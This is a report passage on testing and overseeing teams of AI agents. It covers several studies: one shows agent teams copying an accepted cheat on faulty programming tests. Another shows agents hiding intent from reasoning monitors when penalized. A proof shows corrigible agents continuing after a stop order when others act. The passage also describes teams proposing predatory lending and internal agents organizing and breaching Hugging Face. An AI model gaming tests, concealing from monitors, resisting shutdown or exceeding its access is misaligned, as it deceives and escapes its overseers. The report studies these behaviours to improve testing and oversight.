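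The third prompt made the groups easier to forecast. Stability was clearly positive with it and indistinguishable from zero with the first two, but success rates didn't differ significantly between the three. Under the third prompt, three agents' guesses predicted the group's error no better than those of the best two, which suggests that the agents were following a common pattern more than dividing the work in an intricate way.

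This kind of measurement is better for comparing many groups than for judging a single group. Another of Riedl's tests measured whether a group's past error predicted its future error better than the individual guesses did. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, which is no more than chance would produce, although the pooled evidence was strong.

In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. If three agents succeeded 90% of the time, that trend would give fifteen agents a success rate of about 77%. Results also varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B agents mostly failed to stop the swings, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do. Riedl studied only this one game, so the same instruction might do little for a programming team.

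### Forecasting the right structure for a task

Ideally, a developer would know whether a team will help before building it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure without training any models. The five structures were a single agent, independent agents whose answers the system joined together, an orchestrator with subagents, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The researchers matched the total computing budget across the structures.

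On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On crafting tasks in a Minecraft environment, independent agents averaged 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative loss of 70%. The average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%), so it would have predicted neither result well. Financial questions split naturally into parts, such as company filings and news. Crafting a wall required three quick steps in order. The orchestrator wasted effort by having one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see.

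Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict each combination's score. Its inputs included the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's score on the task, and measurements of the team at work, such as how many messages the agents sent. On combinations left out of the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.373). Its typical error was therefore about 79% as large as the error from always guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79. R² varied depending on which combinations the researchers left out, with a standard deviation of 0.170.

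Most of this predictive power came from facts known before the team runs. Capability, tools and the number of agents alone gave an R² of 0.360, so the other inputs, some of which require running the team first, added very little.

The formula was much better at choosing a structure than at predicting a score. It picked the best of the five structures in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a forecast based only on capability and 20% for a random choice. Choosing is easier because a forecast that is 20 points too high for every structure still ranks them correctly. The analysis also gives a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Extra agents can also hurt below that level. On Terminal-Bench, where a single agent averaged only 34.4%, adding an orchestrator and subagents lowered the score to 27.8%.

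The held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks as the other cases, so the 87% may not apply to a new kind of work. Kim and colleagues consider the choice of structure more stable than the predicted scores when the domain changes. On two of the benchmarks, each combination attempted only 20 tasks, so one task could change a score by five points.

Watching the agents at work improves some forecasts. Sun and colleagues used features of two agents' conversations to predict how much the pair would lose by coordinating, and reached an R² of 0.475 on kinds of puzzle not used in fitting. Such a forecast could help someone spot a struggling team, but because it requires the agents' conversations, a developer can't use it to decide in advance whether to build a team.

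In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator to design a whole team in a single step. They found that the benefit of using several agents still depended on the task's structure, how its answers were checked, and the abilities of both the orchestrator and the subagents.

### Whether individual skill predicts teamwork

Another shortcut would be to test a team's members and assume that good agents make a good team. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested this assumption with ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act at the same moment or in quick succession, and ALEM scores these coordination tasks separately from ordinary ones. The table gives scores at the hardest setting as percentages of the maximum,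 with 95% confidence intervals for coordination.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 (13.5 to 21.5) |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 (2.0 to 6.6) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 (7.7 to 11.3) |
| Networks trained for 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 (5.1 to 6.2) |
| Networks trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 (16.9 to 18.2) |

GPT-5.4 ranked second among the 13 language models on ordinary tasks but coordinated worse than the much smaller Gemma model. Ordinary-task scores were still some guide to coordination, with a rank correlation of about 0.67 across all 13 models and about 0.86 without GPT-5.4. Predictions based on them would usually be roughly right but occasionally very wrong, with no way of knowing which model would be the exception. The ordinary-task scores also came from teams, so they don't purely measure what each model can do alone.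 Safe behavior by individual members may also fail to carry over to the team.

Results from teams of identical models predicted mixed teams' coordination poorly. Tessera and colleagues tried six mixed teams, and all coordinated worse than the average of their members' own teams, by a mean of 3.3 points, although most did slightly better on ordinary tasks. One team combined Gemini with two Gemma models, whose own teams averaged 11.9. It scored 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 after the agents rotated roles and Gemini became the miner.

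The same change to the harness could also affect models differently. Without private notes, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 13.1, while a larger Gemma model's fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Removing messages hurt both models and cut Gemini's score to 5.3.

The trained networks' confidence intervals are narrower than Gemini's, but this doesn't prove that the networks' results varied less from run to run. The width of a confidence interval for an average also depends on the number of runs, and Gemini had only ten at each difficulty.

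### Which kind of team is easier to predict

How well a team's behavior can be predicted depends on what changes, and for most changes, none of the research described here directly compares prompted and jointly trained teams of language models.

| What changes | Probably easier to predict | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same team runs again) | Jointly trained team, on tasks like those it practised | None with enough repeated runs of the same tasks |
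| Partner | Prompted team, if it uses a strong model and the prompt asks it to suit strangers | Only in games, and against small networks instead of trained language models |
| Prompt or harness | Unclear | None |
| Model version | Unclear | None |
| Team size | Unclear | None |
| Task | Unclear for new kinds of task | None that moves both kinds of team to the same new task |

The judgment about repeated runs is based mainly on the high puzzle scores of Zhao and colleagues' trained teams, so it may not hold for harder tasks.

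A simple experiment is still missing on whether trained agents can work with new partners. It would train several coder-and-tester teams from the same language model, using different random seeds, and then pair each coder with the other teams' testers. The shared starting model might give the teams enough in common to work together, or joint training might still lead them to incompatible habits. Zhao and colleagues swapped trained weights between agents, but this put each agent in the wrong role, so it doesn't answer the question. Training with varied partners can also help, as when the Conductor trained with random selections of workers.

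A prompted team's behavior can change suddenly when the supplier replaces the model, even if the customer has edited nothing. If a jointly trained team has its own weights, its owner can avoid this by keeping them. But upgrading to a better base model means training again, and the new agents may settle on different conventions from the old ones. Replacing only one member gives all the others a new partner, so a new agent that performs better alone could still make the team worse.

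## Testing, monitoring and correcting a team

A better agent can make a team worse, so tests need to cover the whole team and measure its behavior as well as its scores. Single-agent tests can't show whether an orchestrator drops a restriction when it divides a task, or whether an agent copies bad behavior from another agent's work.

### One agent against an organization

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team built from the same model on the same 12 tasks, across two settings. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic.

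The first setting was a consultancy, where agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed one another and produced a business proposal. Each of the ten scenarios was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized. In the second setting, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who approved one another's work. One job was to recommend news articles that would get many views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

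To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single consultant the list of roles and told it to simulate their discussion, and they gave the single programmer extra rounds of work. A grading model scored the proposals for business value and on eight ethical criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. For the programs, the researchers measured either views and the share of false articles, or cost and the share of missed sepsis cases.

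With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In one scenario, a bank's most profitable borrowers were often poorer households that kept refinancing or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding such customers by zip code, designing loans to be refinanced after 18 months, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

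Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Leaving out refusals narrowed the average consultancy gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, so most of it remained. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system wrote them gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The grading model gave the same groups 0.42 and 0.85, so it may have overstated the difference somewhat.

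The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the effects of the whole proposal. Agents that raised ethical concerns often got no answer, and their colleagues left them out of later emails. Reviewers didn't help much either. One coder approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, although its own ranking program was more balanced. These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself.

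With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap between the team's and the single agent's ethics scores nearly closed on some tasks but not on others. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 |

On news recommendation, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap between the two was as large as before. GPT-4.1 showed little gap because it scored poorly on ethics even alone. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 arrangements of the consultancy, which made much less difference than the choice of model. Current models may do better than either Claude model in the table, but a developer would have to test teams of them to find out.

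### Agents that would wait if they were alone

People also need to be able to stop a team. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets authorized people correct it or shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if every member is corrigible.

The researchers start from an existing model in which one agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the person may know. They then imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. The numbers are one system's payoffs, which depend on what the other does.

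| This system | Other acts | Other waits | Other shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Shuts down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the other system shut down, waiting pays 5 and acting pays 4, so the system waits. If both wait, each gets 6. But a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too, for 3 instead of 2. If p is the probability that the other system acts, and otherwise it waits, acting is better when

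3p + 4(1 − p) > 2p + 6(1 − p)

which means p > 2/3. Each system would wait for a person if it were alone, and might still act because it distrusts the other.

Rivalry isn't necessary for this. In the paper's main model, the agents and the person all want the same outcome, but the person sometimes makes mistakes. An agent believes that its action is worth μ on average, with standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. If its belief follows a normal distribution, the agent waits when

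|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects a value of 0.4 waits. If two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, and the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55 on average, so the first agent no longer waits. When the values simply add up, corrigible agents stay corrigible in a group of any size.

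The proof concerns agents that calculate expected values from fixed beliefs, and it is uncertain how closely language models resemble them. It can't show how often real teams would resist being stopped, but it is a good reason to test a stop order while other agents are still working, since an agent that stops promptly when alone may have a reason to continue when others do.

### Copying an accepted shortcut

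*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much more direct evidence about language models. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Every agent got a programming problem, and nearly always one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating.

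Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each agent's code from the previous round. The software labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

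That comparison comes from live teams, where agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on those would both see more cheats and commit more. Other experiments avoided this by planting the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with Luna, from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1.

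Luna's cheating rate was already 44% without a cheat to copy, probably because agents read in the prompt that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with that line in their prompt, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such line. Some of the cheating that looks like teammates' influence can therefore come from an ordinary line in the instructions.

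Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When a note in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. The rejected cheats stayed in the record as working examples that other agents could read. Vaid suggests testing whether removing them would stop the spread.

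Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the software had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% when planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated. It carried over more within a single conversation. When agents got a new problem and an empty record, the share that cheated was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't.

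Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had an accepted cheat to copy. However, Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of companies may depend on the model version and setup. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Still, a developer that tested Luna only by itself would have greatly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

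### What developers test

Companies measure how well teams of agents perform. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 gives a BrowseComp score of 93.3% for a team and 88.0% for a single agent.

Companies publish much less about how teams behave. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards was Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between vending businesses, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5. SecureBio had also tested whether GPT-5.6 could coordinate subagents, but that was a capability test too. The Arena tests conduct, but among rivals rather than agents that share a task. Anderson didn't list the cards he had checked, and companies have released several models since, so newer cards may include more.

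With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Planned tests of groups of agents might have led to the same concern earlier and with less damage.

Some methods for testing one agent are hard to extend to a team. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce unacceptable text, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last reply. This works because the earlier messages stay the same. If a new model rewrites one agent's message midway through a team's work, the other agents' later messages no longer fit, so the developer has to run the whole team again.

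Legal duties may not fill the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. Extending those rules to internal models wouldn't by itself make a company run tests like Vaid's, because the rules concern reporting incidents rather than testing a team beforehand.

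### What an overseer can read and change

How a team learned to coordinate affects what people can do about a problem once they find it.

| | Prompted team | Jointly trained team |
|---|---|---|
| What people can read | Instructions, messages and tool logs | The same, plus the reward and the training tasks |
| What they can compare | Versions of the prompt | Versions of the prompt, and checkpoints from different stages of training |
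| Fastest correction | Rewrite an instruction, or remove a tool or channel | The same, but trained habits may persist |
| Deeper correction | Switch to another model | Change the reward or the tasks and train again |
| Who can do this | Usually the company using the team | For the training records and weights, only whoever holds them |

The main advantage of a prompted team is that its owner can respond to a problem the same day they discover it. If a supervisor notices that the reviewer approves programs without running them, they can add a rule or, better, have the harness block approval until the tests have run. They can then repeat the task to see whether the change worked. Paliskara and colleagues fixed the premature food orders in a similar way.

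But people can't always predict what a team will do from its instructions. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had a clear written rule against cheating, yet in some teams almost every agent cheated. Someone who checked only the instructions would have missed this. To find the cheating in the logs, they would have had to read the code as well as the "accepted" label.

The case for trained teams is that training leaves its own evidence. The reward specifies exactly what the process favored, and the owner can look for ways to exploit it before training begins. Afterward, checkpoints can show when a habit appeared. OpenAI similarly traced the rise in unauthorized probing by searching old training transcripts after July.

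This evidence is useful only to someone who knows what to look for. OpenAI hadn't noticed the increase in time, and it used hindsight to improve its monitors before that search. Correction is also slower and may have side effects. For example, Anthropic removed a kind of training that had apparently made Opus 4.7 dishonest, and the next model turned out to be easy to swindle. A jointly trained team may also have had little practice at being interrupted. *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) studies how such teams can adapt to outside instructions that interrupt what they are doing.

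A company that rents a model will probably find a prompted team easier to oversee, because it usually can't see the rewards or checkpoints that would help it inspect a trained team. For a developer that has them, it's less clear which kind of team is easier to oversee. Taking away a permission works equally well on both kinds, as long as the software that enforces permissions has no flaw the agents can exploit.

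### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had its agents' weights, training records and transcripts, but didn't recognize in time that the agents were organizing. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
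| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, traced to agents using the board | The evaluation continued |
| July 4 | The agents' heavy use of the package service made it fail | OpenAI closed a known security hole, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs |

By the last of these alerts, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week. OpenAI's repairs in early July had erased the message board, but only as a side effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem, and two days later the agents rebuilt the board by a different method. OpenAI had treated the outage as a fault in one service. The agents rebuilt the board because they still had impossible tasks and a strong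 tendency to look for help.

OpenAI already had software that monitored the chain of thought of many of its agents, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's August version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI may have improved that version using what it learned from the incident, so a new kind of incident could be harder to catch.

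OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all tool use, and OpenAI has extended misalignment monitoring to its customers' use of Astra's tools. But it found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says such a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, but this protects against poor coordination between agents only if the evaluation includes teams.

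OpenAI also changed its rules for stopping a run. Automatic alerts now go to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to respond to the most severe ones by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules might have helped in June, when an alert went off but the evaluation continued.

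Thirty minutes is still a long time for a team of agents. In the first three hours of the July board, agents posted about 200 messages every half hour. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down severe cases automatically. The shutdown threshold would need to be set carefully, because staff would have a reason to bypass a system that often stopped harmless work.

Monitoring each agent separately may not be enough either. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for spying in 2025 by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks for different subagents. A monitor that sees one transcript at a time could approve every part of such a plan. He also recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably from another family, because copies of one model may go wrong together.

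Finally, OpenAI is building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions. This addresses failures like that of the agent that treated a stranger's "GO" as permission. But such training could also make agents ignore legitimate orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with authority over it, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. Training should therefore include unauthorized orders that the agent must refuse and legitimate ones, such as an order to stop, that it must follow.

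### Why penalties can teach concealment

One remedy is to penalize bad behavior whenever a monitor detects it. In reinforcement learning, this reduces the reward for behavior the monitor can detect, which isn't quite the same as bad behavior.

Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point and costs 2 points when the monitor detects it. If the monitor detects it 80% of the time, the average gain is

1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6

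and training discourages the shortcut. A less visible version that the monitor detects only 20% of the time has an average gain of +0.6, so training encourages it. The agent doesn't need to plan any deception. If some attempts happen to be harder to detect, they score better and become more common.

Vaid cites an experiment from 2025 in which researchers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimization, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. Later research found that penalizing only the final actions can also lead to concealment. Anderson warns that agents in a team might also learn to help one another avoid detection. A developer that trained against its only monitor could see alerts fall without knowing whether the team had improved.

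When a monitor reveals that agents can exploit a test, the safer response is to repair the test and discard the affected attempts, so that agents gain nothing by hiding the exploit. Developers can also keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only to check the results.

OpenAI's plan combines both approaches. The company is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task, which could give agents some incentive to conceal their methods. But these graders also reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. The training has to include solvable tasks, or agents might learn to call every hard task broken.

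### Developer and deployer

One company often trains the model while another builds the team. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists the developer, deploying organization, operator and user as parties whose interests in an agent may conflict, and notes that deciding whose interests come first is partly a governance question.

A reasonable starting point is to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed. The developer knows how it trained the model to treat other agents, and only the developer can change that training. The deployer knows what the work is for and chooses the roles, tools, permissions and number of agents.

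The experiments suggest that the developer's and the deployer's choices both matter. In Vaid's tests, the sentence about acceptance, which is the kind a deployer writes, greatly increased cheating. But Opus 5.5 didn't cheat even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and only its developer could have produced that difference. A deployer that used Luna might reasonably ask why nobody warned it, and the developer might answer that it couldn't test every sentence a customer might add.

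The work was divided the same way in the AI Security Institute's July incident. The institute had set up the test, and Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models. Neither side's mistakes excuse the other's. In the incident at OpenAI, the company had both trained the models and run the test, so it had nobody else to rely on.

Developers could help deployers by telling them whether a model was trained for teamwork and in which roles, publishing conduct tests for a few standard teams, and giving notice before changing a model. Deployers would still have to test their own setup. Otherwise, developers and deployers may each assume that the other has done the testing.

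### A test plan for one team

Suppose a company has a software team made up of AI agents: an orchestrator, three coders and a reviewer, all using the same model. The company wants to know whether the team can safely change code overnight. It first makes a sealed copy of its systems for testing, so that nothing the agents do there can affect the real ones.

The company chooses 40 programming tasks and prepares two versions of each, one of which is solvable. In the other, one visible test expects a wrong answer, as in most of Vaid's experiments, so an honest team can't pass. The company keeps a correct set of tests hidden from the agents. Each task also includes a restriction that doesn't affect the score, such as leaving a certain file unchanged.

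It then runs the usual team and eight variants, each of which changes one thing.

| What varies | Two variants | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Reviewer from another company's model; one coder from an older version | Agents misread each other's reports |
| Prompts | Same instructions reworded; a sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted | Cheating rises after a harmless-looking edit |
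| Team size | One agent with the same token budget; twenty agents | Restrictions get lost, or agents sit idle |
| Channels | Reports to the orchestrator only; a shared record containing an accepted cheat | Warnings don't arrive, or the cheat spreads |

Running each version of each task five times takes 400 runs per setup, or 3,600 for all nine setups. Testing every combination of these choices would take 81 setups and 32,400 runs, so the company would probably add only the combinations that worry it most, such as twenty agents with a planted cheat.

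For each setup, it measures:

- how many solvable tasks pass the hidden tests, and how many pass in all five runs
- how often a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones
- how often the team cheats on an impossible task, and how often it tells the user that the test is wrong
- how often the restriction reaches the agents that need it, and how often they follow it
- how many tokens and how much time the team uses

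*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) makes a comparison like the second measure, reporting pass rates under both an exploitable grader and a strict one so that a high score on the exploitable grader can't hide cheating.

The company uses separate runs to test whether people can correct the team. Halfway through a task, an authorized person orders all the agents to stop, and the company records how long the last agent keeps working. To check for the problem that Agrawal and colleagues describe, some of these runs include an agent that has just announced it will continue regardless. In others, a sender without authority tells the agents to go beyond their task. A good team obeys the stop order and ignores the unauthorized instruction. The company could also give a person only the team's messages and ask them who made a particular decision and why,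 then check the answers against the full logs.

The company should count each five-agent run as one observation, because its agents influence one another. If the usual team doesn't cheat in any of its 200 impossible runs, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Running each setup 200 times gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 4% to 12%. Both figures assume independent runs, but each task appears five times, so the real uncertainty is larger and adding tasks would help more than adding repeats.

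Before starting, the company should decide which results would stop it from deploying the team. It should also set some tasks aside for checking any fixes. It can run a smaller version of the plan whenever the model, prompt or harness changes. For a jointly trained team, the company would also test the agents with partners from separate training runs, as in cross-play, and compare several checkpoints.

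Agents may behave better when they suspect a test, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges in its evaluations of Astra. A team that passes could therefore start on real work, with a person approving it each morning before it takes effect. If the team breaks restrictions more often in this work than it did in the sealed copy, the company should trust the test result less and keep the approvals.
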